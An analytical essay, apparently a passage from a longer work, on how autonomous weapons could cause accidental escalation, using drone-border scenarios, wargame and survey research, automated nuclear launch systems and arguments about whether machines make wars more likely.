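The argument applies only when both sides have autonomous weapons, as Altmann and Sauer accept. It also depends on how far apart the drones are, how fast their missiles fly and what each side has authorised its drones to do.

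### Two minutes on the border

An accidental battle between Arvia's and Belmar's border drones would be over within minutes. Suppose each country has 200 drones in the air, armed with small missiles, and the two fleets are about a kilometre apart, a distance the missiles cover in four seconds. Operators watch on screens and can order their own drones to stop.

| Time after the flash | What the machines do | What people can do |
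|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Sunlight flashes off a Belmarian lorry, and an Arvian drone's software classifies it as a rocket launch | Nothing, because nobody has seen an alert |
| 0.3 seconds | The drone fires at the lorry | An alert appears on an Arvian operator's screen |
| 0.8 seconds | Belmar's software detects the launch, which is real, and two drones fire back | An alert appears in Belmar |
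| 5 seconds | The missiles have hit, the lorry driver is dead, and more drones are firing | Both operators have read their alerts |
| 20 seconds | About 50 drones are fighting | The Arvian operator has replayed the footage, sees that there was no rocket and orders a stop |
| 25 seconds | Arvia's drones stop firing, but Belmar's continue | Belmar's operator sees a genuine Arvian attack and has no obvious reason to stop |
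| 2 minutes | The nearby drones have run out of missiles | Officers are phoning their superiors |
| 30 minutes | Nothing | Ministers in both capitals are deciding whether to retaliate |

Nobody could have prevented the first shot once the light had flashed. The best chance came weeks earlier, when officials decided how far apart to keep the drones and what rules they would follow. They could have required a second sensor to confirm any launch. They could also have kept the drones ten kilometres apart, where a missile takes 40 seconds to arrive, giving an operator the 20 seconds needed to check the footage before deciding whether to fire back.

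The Arvian operator's order to stop may even make things worse. Burgess Laird points out in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that a lull in an enemy's attacks can be a signal of restraint. Software written to exploit every tactical opportunity might respond to the lull by attacking harder. The order also can't reach a drone that has lost its radio link or has no antenna.

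The battle ends after two minutes and is not yet a war. If ministers haven't authorised longer-range weapons to respond by themselves, they can take hours to decide what to do next. They would have to decide with a man dead and two conflicting accounts of who fired first, and Belmar's account, that Arvia did, would be true. If either government also feared a disarming first strike, it might feel it had less time. So machines can start a battle at machine speed, but people, who may be frightened and badly informed, usually still decide whether it becomes a war.

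Even very reliable software would make such mistakes fairly often. Together, the 400 drones on this border fly about 3.5 million hours a year. If the software mistakes something harmless for an attack once in a million hours, there would be three or four false alarms a year. Most would probably come on quiet days, when the two sides could sort them out, but a single false alarm during a crisis could cause an escalation neither side wanted.

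False alarms of this kind also occurred during the Cold War. Altmann and Sauer mention some caused by sunlight reflected off clouds and by training tapes accidentally fed into an early-warning system. Each time, people checked again and found that no attack was coming. They had time to check because a ballistic missile took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and a bomber took hours.

Unlike soldiers, drones have no instinct to protect themselves, so a government could order them to accept the first hit and wait. Altmann and Sauer list this advantage among the claims of people who favour the weapons. Whether it works depends on how many drones the enemy could destroy during the wait. Arvia could easily wait if it stood to lose only ten of its 200 drones before an operator had checked the footage, but few commanders would wait if they stood to lose 150.

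### When two programs meet

Altmann and Sauer's simplest example of untested interaction comes from a bookshop. In April 2011, two sellers on Amazon were using programs to set the price of an out-of-print biology textbook. One program priced its copy just below the other seller's. The other priced its own at about 1.27 times the first seller's, perhaps because that seller didn't have the book and would have had to buy it. Each rule made sense alone. Together they raised the price by about 27% a round, until it reached $23.7 million and one of the sellers noticed. (Nobody bought the book.)

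As in Richardson's equations, whether an exchange dies down depends on the product of the two sides' responses, so neither side can predict the outcome from its own program alone.

Suppose that Arvia's software fires 1.5 shots for every shot it detects, and Belmar's fires 0.6. The product is 0.9, so each round is a little smaller than the last. One false detection by Arvia's software leads to about 24 shots altogether before the shooting stops. Belmar then installs an update that raises its software's rate to 0.8. It tests the update in a simulated battle against a copy of itself, where the product is 0.64 and the shooting dies down quickly. But against Arvia's software the product is now 1.2, and the exchange grows until the drones run out of missiles.

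The example also suggests a precaution that doesn't require the rival's cooperation. If Belmar limits its drones to half a shot for each shot they detect, the product falls to 0.75 and the exchange dies down again. If both sides keep their figures below one, the product will be too. Real software would be harder to control, because it doesn't respond in a fixed ratio. One side's program might classify the other's evasive turn as the start of an attack, a mistake that would never show up in tests against a copy that turns differently.

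### What stopped the flash crash?

Altmann and Sauer's more alarming comparison is with the stock market. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as fast. A large investor's program had been selling futures contracts, which are bets on where the market will go, with little regard to price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another.

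The pause that mattered came when the exchange's computer automatically stopped trading in the main futures contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the contract's price steadied and began to rise, although some individual shares kept falling for several minutes. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Altmann and Sauer write that "circuit breakers" set up by the authorities suspended high-speed trading and prevented further damage, which suggests a broader halt than the one that occurred. The circuit breakers for the whole stock market never came into operation, because prices had not fallen far enough.

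This worked without anyone having to think quickly, because people had written the rule in advance and a machine applied it. So human slowness alone doesn't explain why a "flash war" might be harder to stop.

The exchange, however, had authority over every trader, and its pause stopped them all at once. Nobody has that authority over Arvia and Belmar. If only Arvia's software pauses for five seconds, Belmar's can fire on Arvia throughout. The traders who came back after the pause also had a good idea of what the shares were worth, whereas two governments in battle may have no trustworthy information about each other's intentions. Deaths also can't be undone the way trades can be cancelled.

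In other respects war should be easier to stop than runaway trading. A program can buy and sell the same contract thousands of times without using anything up, but a drone has a few missiles and perhaps an hour of battery. A battle between drones therefore tends to end when they run out, unless the software that controls them can also bring in other forces. A government can limit the danger by keeping its border drones separate from its long-range missiles. It would lose some military efficiency by doing this, since weapons are connected so that they can respond together.

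Governments can also build pauses into their own forces. Arvia could program its drones to fire no more than ten missiles before an operator must approve the next one. In the example, that would have kept Arvia's part in the battle small without any agreement. But the limit would be most dangerous to Arvia in a real swarm attack, the case its commanders worry about, so they might remove it at the start of a crisis.

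### Would commanders give up control?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, takes a more conditional view. In *When Speed Kills* (2019), he focuses on how fast autonomous weapons can operate and how much they reduce human control over battlefield decisions. The two don't have to go together. A fast interceptor that can only shoot down incoming missiles poses little risk of escalation, while a slow drone that searches a foreign coast for a week without contact could cause a serious incident. Horowitz also stresses that states are uncertain about what these weapons can do and that the weapons' programming is opaque.

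Speed can frighten governments even if the weapons work perfectly. At a seminar described in NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz said that fighting at machine speed could help a country win sooner but also make it lose sooner. A nuclear power that fears a sudden conventional defeat might let local commanders launch nuclear weapons, or plan to launch them as soon as its sensors report an attack. But Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that nuclear powers already plan for the possibility of losing a conventional war, so a faster defeat would not necessarily surprise them into taking such steps.

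The same article argues that commanders may refuse weapons they can't control, even if they aren't thinking about world peace, because armed forces want systems that work and don't fire at the wrong moment. Altmann and Sauer similarly argue that commanders have a motive to keep people involved when swarms might shoot at their own side faster than anyone could intervene. Some soldiers are cautious even when the machine performs just as well. In a survey that Horowitz cites, troops who might need air support preferred aircraft with pilots on board to drones with identical capabilities.

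But armed forces have also trusted machines too much. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. Horowitz attributes the errors to false confidence in the system meant to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The Patriots had human crews, but they did not prevent the errors. Psychologists call the tendency to trust machines too much automation bias. In an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people monitored a set of instruments, some with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid and some without one. The people with the aid did worse. They missed events that it did not flag, and followed its advice when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

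Horowitz suggests that the two tendencies dominate at different times. When a technology is new and fashionable, people expect more from it than it can do. After some failures they trust it less than they should, and with experience their expectations come to match its performance. The danger of escalation is greatest in the early period, if armed forces put the technology into service then. In the period of distrust, they may reject something useful, such as software that spots a false missile warning sooner and gives leaders more time to think. Horowitz admits that not every technology goes through this cycle and that there is almost no evidence yet about AI in nuclear forces.

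He thinks the appeal of risky automation depends mainly on whether a country trusts its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country that does has little to gain from it. But if a country doubts that ability, as may be true of North Korea or Pakistan, it may accept more risk of an accident for a better chance of hitting back. Dictators have another motive to automate, because they may worry that their officers would disobey an order to launch.

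All this is more reassuring about nuclear weapons than about drones, and a drone fired the first shots on Arvia's border. A government will test a nuclear launch system for years, but it may send out a $500 drone with software written last week because losing it hardly matters. Commanders who would never let a computer launch a nuclear missile might therefore let thousands of drones return fire on their own.

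### What wargames have found

Autonomous swarms have never faced each other in a crisis between major powers, so researchers have used wargames to see how people might handle them. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study of conventional crises and conflicts by RAND, an American research institute, included a game in which the players' forces had AI and autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and the systems' speed led to escalation the players had not intended.

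The players also changed the autonomy settings to show resolve. By giving the machines more freedom, they warned the other side that a further step might bring a response that nobody would stop. This resembles the threat that "leaves something to chance", and it means a government may deliberately give up some control as a way of bargaining. The signal would be difficult to send outside a game, because a rival can't see a software setting. A government would have to announce the change and hope to be believed.

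The team also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting the signals that deterrence depends on, especially signals meant to calm a crisis. Crewed forces seemed to deter better than uncrewed ones, though replacing them with uncrewed forces did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment to an ally.

One game can show that a sequence of events is possible and help planners notice something they had overlooked, but it can't show how likely that sequence is. If a game is played once and escalates, the true rate of escalation could be anywhere from 2.5% to 100% by the usual statistical standard. People playing the same crisis with slower weapons might have escalated too. RAND called its study exploratory and recommended more games with other scenarios.

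Researchers have since called for games that work more like experiments. An article in War on the Rocks describes games in which the designers control the variables, run the game many times and test particular hypotheses. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a series of this kind from early 2023. The players had at least ten years' experience in national security, and the designers randomly varied how much they knew about a rival great power's use of AI. The series tested whether uncertainty about a rival's AI changes people's decisions, which is one of Horowitz's concerns, but not what happens when two sides' software interacts faster than people can follow.

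In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) changed the rules of a commercial tabletop wargame to include fully autonomous combat vehicles. They studied how well the vehicles would fight in a small engagement, not whether the fighting would spread.

To test the danger that Altmann and Sauer describe, researchers would need separate teams to write or choose each side's software. They would then need to run the programs against each other without testing them together first, and repeat the crisis many times with and without a delay for human approval. Computers could run the battles in seconds, but people would still have to play the governments, since governments decide what follows the fighting.

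### Can a machine make a threat believable?

The same loss of control might prevent wars. Suppose Arvia threatens to use nuclear weapons if Belmar crosses a certain line, and Belmar has nuclear weapons too. Carrying out the threat would be suicidal, so Belmar may not believe it. Thomas Schelling compared such contests to a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car will probably win, because the other driver is now the only one who can avoid the crash. An automatic launch system could make Arvia's threat believable in the same way, because it would launch even though launching would be suicidal.

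The Soviet Union built a partly automated system for nuclear retaliation, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. By most accounts, once officials had switched it on, it monitored for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected them and could not reach the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to officers in a protected bunker, so a person still made the final decision. The system was meant to guarantee retaliation even if the leaders were dead. That could deter an attack and also reduce the pressure on leaders to launch early on an uncertain warning.

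Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) worry in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a state might use an automated nuclear launch system to protect an invasion. They tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain, which *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes in full. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its troops. Some respondents read that Vladimir Putin had threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. Others read the same threat and were also told that an AI system would launch the weapon automatically.

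Among 800 members of the public, automating the threat raised the estimated chance that Russia would carry it out by about 12 percentage points, and the estimated chance of an accidental launch by about 13 points. The share who strongly opposed crossing Russia's line rose from 11% to 20%. A second survey of about 1,060 people used milder wording that left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but the effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

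In the third experiment, 117 members of Parliament read both versions. Their support for crossing Russia's line was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. Yet they did not find the automated threat noticeably more believable. They put the likelihood of nuclear use at 39.1% with automation and 38.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 2026 article's summary, that automation made threats more credible, is right about the public but not about the MPs.

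This fits poorly with the theory, which says automation works by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and backed down to avoid the worst case. Or they may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. Either is possible, but the effect was nine points among 117 people, so it would be wise to repeat the study before relying much on the result.

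The experiments also provide little evidence about retaliation. The automated threat protected an invader, so if such threats work in real life, they would help aggressors and make conquest more tempting. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have to convince its rival of this, which is difficult with software, and a rival that suspected a bluff might ignore the threat.

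Even if automated retaliation deters attacks, it makes war less likely only if it prevents more wars than it starts. Suppose it reduces the yearly chance of a deliberate attack from 1% to 0.4%. If the yearly chance of a false launch is 0.3%, the total risk falls to 0.7%. If it is 0.8%, the total rises to 1.2%. Nobody knows the real figures, and nuclear attacks are so rare that engineers would have to train and test the system mostly on simulated ones.

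In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the computer was wrong and reported a malfunction. Perimeter looked for actual explosions, so this error should not have set it off. But the system in the Estonian scenario would launch as soon as Russia's sensors detected a NATO missile or strike aircraft, without a person to judge whether the warning was false.

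### Slowing things down

Several proposals try to give people back the time that machine-speed fighting takes away. Horowitz suggests an autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Their warships had been manoeuvring dangerously close to each other, and the agreement set rules for such encounters and a way to share information about them. Horowitz thinks it reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". A version for autonomous systems would encourage states to tell each other about the systems they deploy and to report accidents quickly.

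On the border, such an agreement would be most useful after the first two minutes, when Arvia could tell Belmar through an agreed channel that its software had made a mistake. Belmar would still have to decide whether to believe this, since a government that had attacked on purpose might say the same thing, and Horowitz acknowledges that it is hard to prove that a software action was accidental. Altmann and Sauer propose tamper-resistant records of everything that passes between a weapon's sensors, its controls and its operator. They want the records to check whether states obey a ban on autonomous weapons, but these could also help Arvia show what had happened, if it were willing to reveal so much about how its drones work.

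Some precautions may be worth taking even if the other side doesn't take them. Breaking Defense reports on a tabletop game, run by the American research institutes Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, about how uncrewed aircraft and ships could avoid collisions with Chinese ones. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for these craft even if China rejected the rules or agreed to them and then broke them. This makes sense for collisions, which hurt both sides, but a rule to hold fire is harder to adopt alone because the other side can take advantage of it.

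Altmann and Sauer also considered an agreement that would keep rival swarms apart and forbid attacks by autonomous weapons on nuclear forces. That separation would have prevented most of the trouble on Arvia's border. But they doubted that any state with such weapons would accept the loss of military capability, so they preferred a complete ban. This is an odd reason to prefer a ban, which would take away even more. They thought a ban would also deal with the legal and ethical objections.

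Governments have come closest to agreement on nuclear launch. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar commitments. These countries are four of the nine nuclear powers, and Russia, which inherited the Soviet Perimeter system, is not among them. The commitments are statements of policy without inspections. They also allow AI in early warning, where a wrong assessment reported with high confidence could mislead the person deciding whether to launch.

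Less has been agreed on conventional weapons. Sixty countries have endorsed a non-binding, American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The autonomous incidents agreement was still a proposal when Horowitz wrote about it in spring 2026. The two-year UN talks that states agreed to in November 2026 could eventually lead to a requirement for human control over attacks, which would slow machines down if states obeyed it. But the talks are held under a humanitarian law treaty meant mainly to protect civilians and soldiers from particular weapons. A drone can attack a lawful target by mistake during a crisis without breaking that law.

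## Do leaders choose war more readily when machines take the risks?

A rule that a person must approve every attack would not restrain a government that wants to attack. But it still has to explain its soldiers' deaths to their families and to voters, or at least to its own generals. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that replacing soldiers with machines removes much of this political pressure, so governments will start more wars. Defense Priorities' *Rise of the AI Soldiers* (2026) gives a similar warning.

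Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that the effect grows as the weapons improve, because a capable robot can go without the soldiers a clumsy one needs nearby to guard and repair it. Better software may spare civilians, but it also makes war more tempting, so engineers can't solve this problem by making the weapons more accurate.

Weapons that reduce deaths in each war could therefore still increase total deaths by making wars more frequent. Suppose a typical war kills 2,000 of the attacker's soldiers and 10,000 other people. If machines cut the attacker's losses to 200, each war kills 10,200 people instead of 12,000. About 18% more wars would bring total deaths back to the original level.

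It is less certain that the effect keeps growing. If one generation of machines cuts the attacker's expected deaths from 2,000 to 200 and the next cuts them to 20, the second saves only a tenth as many lives. But political reactions don't closely follow the number of deaths, and even 20 can end a mission.

### Do casualties hold leaders back?

Eighteen American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, the capital of Somalia, in October 1993. Within days, President Bill Clinton announced that American troops would leave the country. A small number of deaths can change a government's policy, at least in a war that voters care little about.

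Low risk can also remove a legal obstacle. The US War Powers Resolution generally requires a president to stop "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011 Barack Obama's administration continued air operations over Libya past that limit, using drones and crewed aircraft. It argued that these operations were not hostilities, partly because American forces faced little danger.

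But a rich country can already fight a weak one at little risk without autonomous weapons. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, mostly with crewed aircraft, and lost nobody in combat. Machines would therefore remove little risk from bombing a country that can't shoot back effectively. They would make more difference on the ground, where soldiers still die in large numbers. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, expects automation to strengthen armies more than air forces for this reason. A government that would once have stopped at bombing might then consider an invasion.

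Russia is a difficult case for the claim because Vladimir Putin continued the war in Ukraine even though, by Western estimates, more than a million Russian soldiers had been killed or wounded there by mid-2025. But the casualties did cause him trouble. Hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country after he called up reservists in September 2022, and the government has since relied mainly on large payments to volunteers. RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition* reports that the Russian military wants machines to replace soldiers, not just to help them, and expects this to reduce its losses. Even a leader who can ignore voters has a reason to want robots if he must pay heavily for every recruit.

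### Better odds, cheaper wars and more popular ones

Leaders also consider whether they would win and what they would gain. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, models all of this in a confrontation between two major powers over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving a state's chances of success, lowering the economic cost of war or increasing the political benefits of fighting.

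A much simpler calculation shows how each of these could work. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, write that a state is willing to fight when

pv − c > 0

where p is its chance of winning, v is the value of what it would win and c is the cost of the war. Suppose Arvia wants to seize Corland, which Belmar may defend. Corland is worth 100 to Arvia's leaders, they have a 40% chance of winning, and the war would cost them 50. The expected gain is 40, so they stay at home. They would attack if autonomous weapons raised their chance to 55%, lowered the cost to 35, or made victory so popular that it was worth 130.

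According to the dissertation, none of these effects is guaranteed. In the example, Belmar could buy the same weapons and push Arvia's chance back down to 40%. A war between machines might also destroy more than expected, and voters might give a leader little credit for a victory won by robots. The effects are also marginal, so they matter most when a government is already close to attacking. If the war would have cost Arvia 90 without the three improvements, all three together would not have been enough to justify an attack. The expected gain would have risen to 71.5, and the cost would have fallen only to 75.

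The dissertation recommends that the United States use technology to improve its chances of winning and to make mobilisation cheaper, and put less effort into making the fighting itself cheaper. This should make its promises to defend other countries more believable. If Belmar can get its forces to Corland quickly and cheaply, Arvia has more reason to expect them there.

The dissertation also tested how the Russian public would react to a proposed military intervention. Robotic technology had no significant effect on support for it, and moral arguments had the most influence. This is modest evidence against the idea that robots make a war popular. A survey can miss a real effect if it has too few respondents, and Russians may hesitate to tell a stranger what they think of a war. Public opinion also constrains Putin less than it constrains a leader who could lose the next election.

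### What surveys can show about public support

Survey experiments can test whether the public objects less to war when machines take the risks, by telling some people that soldiers will fight and others that machines will. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* reports experiments on how combat drones affect Americans' support for military action. The effects were important but "nuanced", so they don't show that the public will accept any war in which its own soldiers are safe.

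Many people dislike weapons that choose their own targets. A government that used them could therefore lose some support, even as it gained some by protecting its soldiers. The war would become more popular overall only if the gain were larger than the loss.

The dislike seems to depend partly on how well people think the weapons work. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans, attitudes varied significantly with whether people believed autonomous weapons make more errors than human-operated ones. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks influenced people similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state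 made no significant difference.

These results give some support to the idea that war becomes more tempting as the weapons improve. If people object to autonomous weapons mainly because they expect mistakes, more reliable weapons will meet less opposition. But both experiments measured support for using a type of weapon, and someone may prefer that robots fight a war and still oppose the war.

### Cheap threats against weak and strong opponents

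Governments often use weapons to threaten, and the threat may get them what they want without a fight. But a government that would never fight can make the same threat as one that would. The usual way to make a threat believable is to do something a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as spending money to move an army to the border or making a public promise that would be humiliating to break.

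Some researchers have argued that machines make this harder, because sending a drone doesn't show much determination. Sterbenz and Trager disagree about cases where one side is much stronger. If Arvia would lose very little in a war, Corland can easily believe that Arvia would fight it, so Arvia doesn't need to prove its resolve by making a sacrifice.

Machines make much less difference to a leader's choice when the two sides are equals. Suppose Arvia's government loses 4 in any war, and another 12 if it fights with soldiers instead of machines. Belmar can also do damage worth 200 by bombarding Arvia's cities, while Corland can't.

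| Arvia's opponent | Chance of winning | Smallest gain worth a war fought by soldiers | Smallest gain worth a war fought by machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corland, much weaker | 80% | 20 | 5 |
| Belmar, equally strong | 50% | 432 | 408 |

Machines save Arvia the same 12 in both wars. That reduces the smallest gain worth fighting for by three quarters against Corland, but by less than 6% against Belmar, because most of Arvia's losses in that war would be damage at home. Arvia might now threaten Corland over fishing rights or an insult to its ambassador, disputes it would once have ignored. Sterbenz and Trager expect strong states with autonomous weapons to make more threats over minor issues like these. They suggest that American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and elsewhere may already reflect the smaller losses from getting involved.

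Threats that carry little risk for the state making them can still lead to war. Private demands are often persuasive because the state making them takes a risk, such as driving its opponent into a hostile alliance. A very powerful state risks so little that its opponent may not be able to tell from its private demands how much it cares. It may rely instead on its reputation for carrying out threats, and the weaker state may resist to protect its own reputation. The two could then fight over something that neither thought worth a war. Sterbenz and Trager accept that reputations also help states make clear what they would fight for, but they expect the net effect to be more conflict.

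When both sides can do serious damage, a government still has to show that it would accept heavy losses. One way is to station a few troops where an attack would kill them, as the United States did in West Berlin during the Cold War. The garrison could not have held the city, but the soldiers' deaths would have made it very hard for the United States to stay out of a war. Drones could not have served this purpose. Sterbenz and Trager expect that as machines take over more of the fighting, the willingness to put people in danger will become an even stronger signal.

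This complicates the advice to make American mobilisation cheaper. A potential aggressor has to consider both that an ally is more likely to send forces if it can do so cheaply, and that their arrival is then weaker evidence that the ally will stay once its own cities come under attack.

### Can machines settle a war?

Gartzke agrees that wars will be more frequent when they put fewer people at risk, but expects them to resolve less of what is in dispute. Fighting shows governments which side is stronger and how much each is prepared to suffer, which they could not learn from each other's claims. A battle between robots can show whose robots are better, but it reveals little about how much either government would sacrifice, because both bought the robots to avoid losing people.

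This is compatible with Sterbenz and Trager's argument, because a state's threat to take a low-risk action can be believable even when its threat to take a riskier one is not. Corland may be sure that Arvia would bombard it for a week and still doubt that Arvia would send soldiers to occupy it. If Corland can survive a week of bombardment, it may refuse to give in, and the war that started more easily then drags on.

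Gartzke fears that the violence would move towards civilians. If only one side has robots, the weaker side can destroy any number of them without hurting its opponent much, so it must either concede or find people to attack, perhaps through terrorism or by bombing the stronger side's allies. The American withdrawal from Somalia suggests that such attacks could work. A government may have chosen machines because it is sensitive to casualties, and it may not care enough about the war to accept many.

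If both sides have robots, the side that loses its robots can build more instead of admitting defeat. The winner then has to destroy the other side's factories, and if that fails it may threaten the population. Gartzke points out that bombing did not persuade Saddam Hussein to leave Kuwait in 1991, and that a ground invasion had to drive his army out. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that air power failed again in the 2026 war on Iran, even with the help of AI.

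The bombing of Yugoslavia is a partial counterexample. NATO got most of what it wanted when the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, gave way in June 1999, though no NATO soldier had died in combat. But the side that conceded had suffered, because the bombing killed hundreds of civilians and damaged bridges, factories and power supplies. Russia's attacks on Ukrainian cities are weaker evidence for Gartzke's argument than they may seem. Both armies in the ground war there can still find plenty of soldiers to kill, so a shortage of human targets can't explain the attacks.

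Gartzke also allows for a more peaceful result. A weak state that expects to lose to machines, and is unwilling to attack civilians, may concede before fighting begins. Automation would then change where wars happen as well as make them more common. No war has yet been fought entirely between machines, so all of this is prediction.

If Gartzke is right about civilians, leaders who fight with autonomous weapons would still suffer politically for casualties, but the dead would be civilians at home instead of soldiers abroad. A leader who foresaw that would have much less reason to attack. The danger is that a leader expects a war without casualties and learns too late that the enemy can attack civilians instead.

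### What happens after a drone is shot down?

Machines may make confrontations easier both to start and to stop. *Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) begins with two incidents from 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia denied losing an aircraft and did nothing visible in response. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. Russia bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, struck a Turkish supply convoy, sent warships with air-defence missiles to the Mediterranean and imposed economic sanctions.

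The two aircraft differed in other ways besides whether they carried a pilot. A jet costs far more than a small drone, and its loss is harder to hide. Russia also couldn't easily threaten Turkey a second time over a drone it had denied owning. The two cases fit the theory that people demand revenge for a death but not for a lost machine, but they can't prove it.

Lin-Greenberg therefore ran experiments that changed the aircraft but kept the crisis the same. He put some in surveys of the public and of military personnel, and ran others as wargames. In the wargames, military players responded to the loss of an aircraft or to an intruder in their airspace. The teams he compared faced almost the same problem, but he varied whether the aircraft had a crew. He also studied American reconnaissance during the Cold War and Israel's use of drones since the 1960s.

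Lin-Greenberg found strong support for a theory that governments use force more often when they can send drones, because they don't have to fear casualties. The theory also holds that a confrontation is less likely to escalate if a government sends a drone where it would otherwise have sent a crewed aircraft. Losing a drone creates less demand for retaliation, and the pictures it sends back may help commanders choose a more limited response. He concludes that the spread of drones will make military confrontations more frequent, but that these are unlikely to escalate.

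In the Cold War cases, losing an aircraft also rarely led to anything serious. The Soviet Union and China shot down dozens of American military aircraft outside combat zones. The United States usually refused to acknowledge lost drones, even when its rivals displayed the wreckage in their capitals, and mostly sent strongly worded protests when it lost people. After North Korea shot down a navy reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 Americans, the United States mobilised a large force but did not attack.

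Two more recent incidents show a limit of the theory. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. Donald Trump approved retaliatory air strikes, then cancelled them because they might have killed 150 people, which he thought disproportionate for an aircraft with nobody in it. Six months later, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States bombed the militia that it blamed and soon afterwards used a drone to kill Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most powerful generals. Iran replied with ballistic missiles aimed at bases that housed American troops. The lack of a pilot had made it easier for Trump to hold back in June, but using a drone to kill Soleimani did not stop Iran from retaliating.

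A defender may also fire more readily at an intruder with no crew, which would produce more incidents even if each is less serious. The experiments concern only the loss of single aircraft. A country that lost ten thousand drones in a morning might have no deaths to avenge, but if it depended on those drones to stop an invasion, it would have a strong military reason to strike back at once. Autonomous drones might also return fire before anyone noticed that the lost aircraft had no crew.

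### More small clashes or a greater chance of major war?

More small clashes make a major war more likely unless the chance that each one escalates falls enough to offset the increase. Suppose Arvia and Belmar have ten confrontations involving crewed aircraft in a decade, each with a 5% chance of becoming a major war.

| Confrontations in a decade | Chance that each becomes a major war | Chance of at least one major war |
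|---|---|---|
| 10, with crewed aircraft | 5% | 40% |
| 30, with drones | 2% | 45% |
| 30, with drones | 1% | 26% |

If drones triple the number of confrontations, the chance that each one escalates must fall by roughly two thirds to keep the overall danger the same. Experiments can show that people are less inclined to avenge a drone, but they can't provide the real figures for this table. The risk also depends on how governments use the drones. If Arvia replaces its crewed flights with drones and flies no more often, the risk should fall, but if it keeps all its crewed flights and adds twenty drone missions, the risk rises unless those missions never escalate.

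Most of the evidence concerns small uses of force. Sterbenz and Trager cite a count of 568 American drone strikes between 2002 and 2015, in which no pilot died. These strikes show that a government can repeatedly use machines to kill people in other countries without much debate at home. None of them started a major war, but the targets were mostly armed groups in countries that could not have fought the United States, and some of those countries' governments privately accepted the strikes. The strikes are therefore very weak evidence of how the United States would behave towards China.

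For major wars, the evidence is mostly theory and expert judgement. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025), by Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND, considers how AI could contribute to such a war. AI might give a state a military or economic advantage that it wants to exploit, or lead a rival to attack before that advantage arrives. It might reduce the casualties and material losses that come with aggression. It might cause so much upheaval at home that leaders look for an enemy abroad. Machines could also take military action by accident, or give leaders bad or overly aggressive advice.

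Burdette and colleagues think none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit the risk further. This agrees with Sterbenz and Trager's view that machines barely change how much equally matched states lose by fighting. But nuclear deterrence does little to prevent war between two states that have no nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies, and such a war could kill hundreds of thousands of people without counting as a war between great powers. Governments may also weaken human oversight to make their weapons faster.

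Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose to restore some of the political deterrent to war by requiring a significant human presence on the battlefield alongside autonomous weapons. They also want governments to publish detailed reports on how they use the weapons and to admit independent observers to command centres, because a war fought with few soldiers has few witnesses. Few governments are likely to accept the requirement for human presence, since they would be putting their own soldiers in danger partly to make themselves more reluctant to fight. Soldiers beside the machines would make leaders slower to start a confrontation, but if Lin-Greenberg is right, the soldiers' deaths could make it harder to end.
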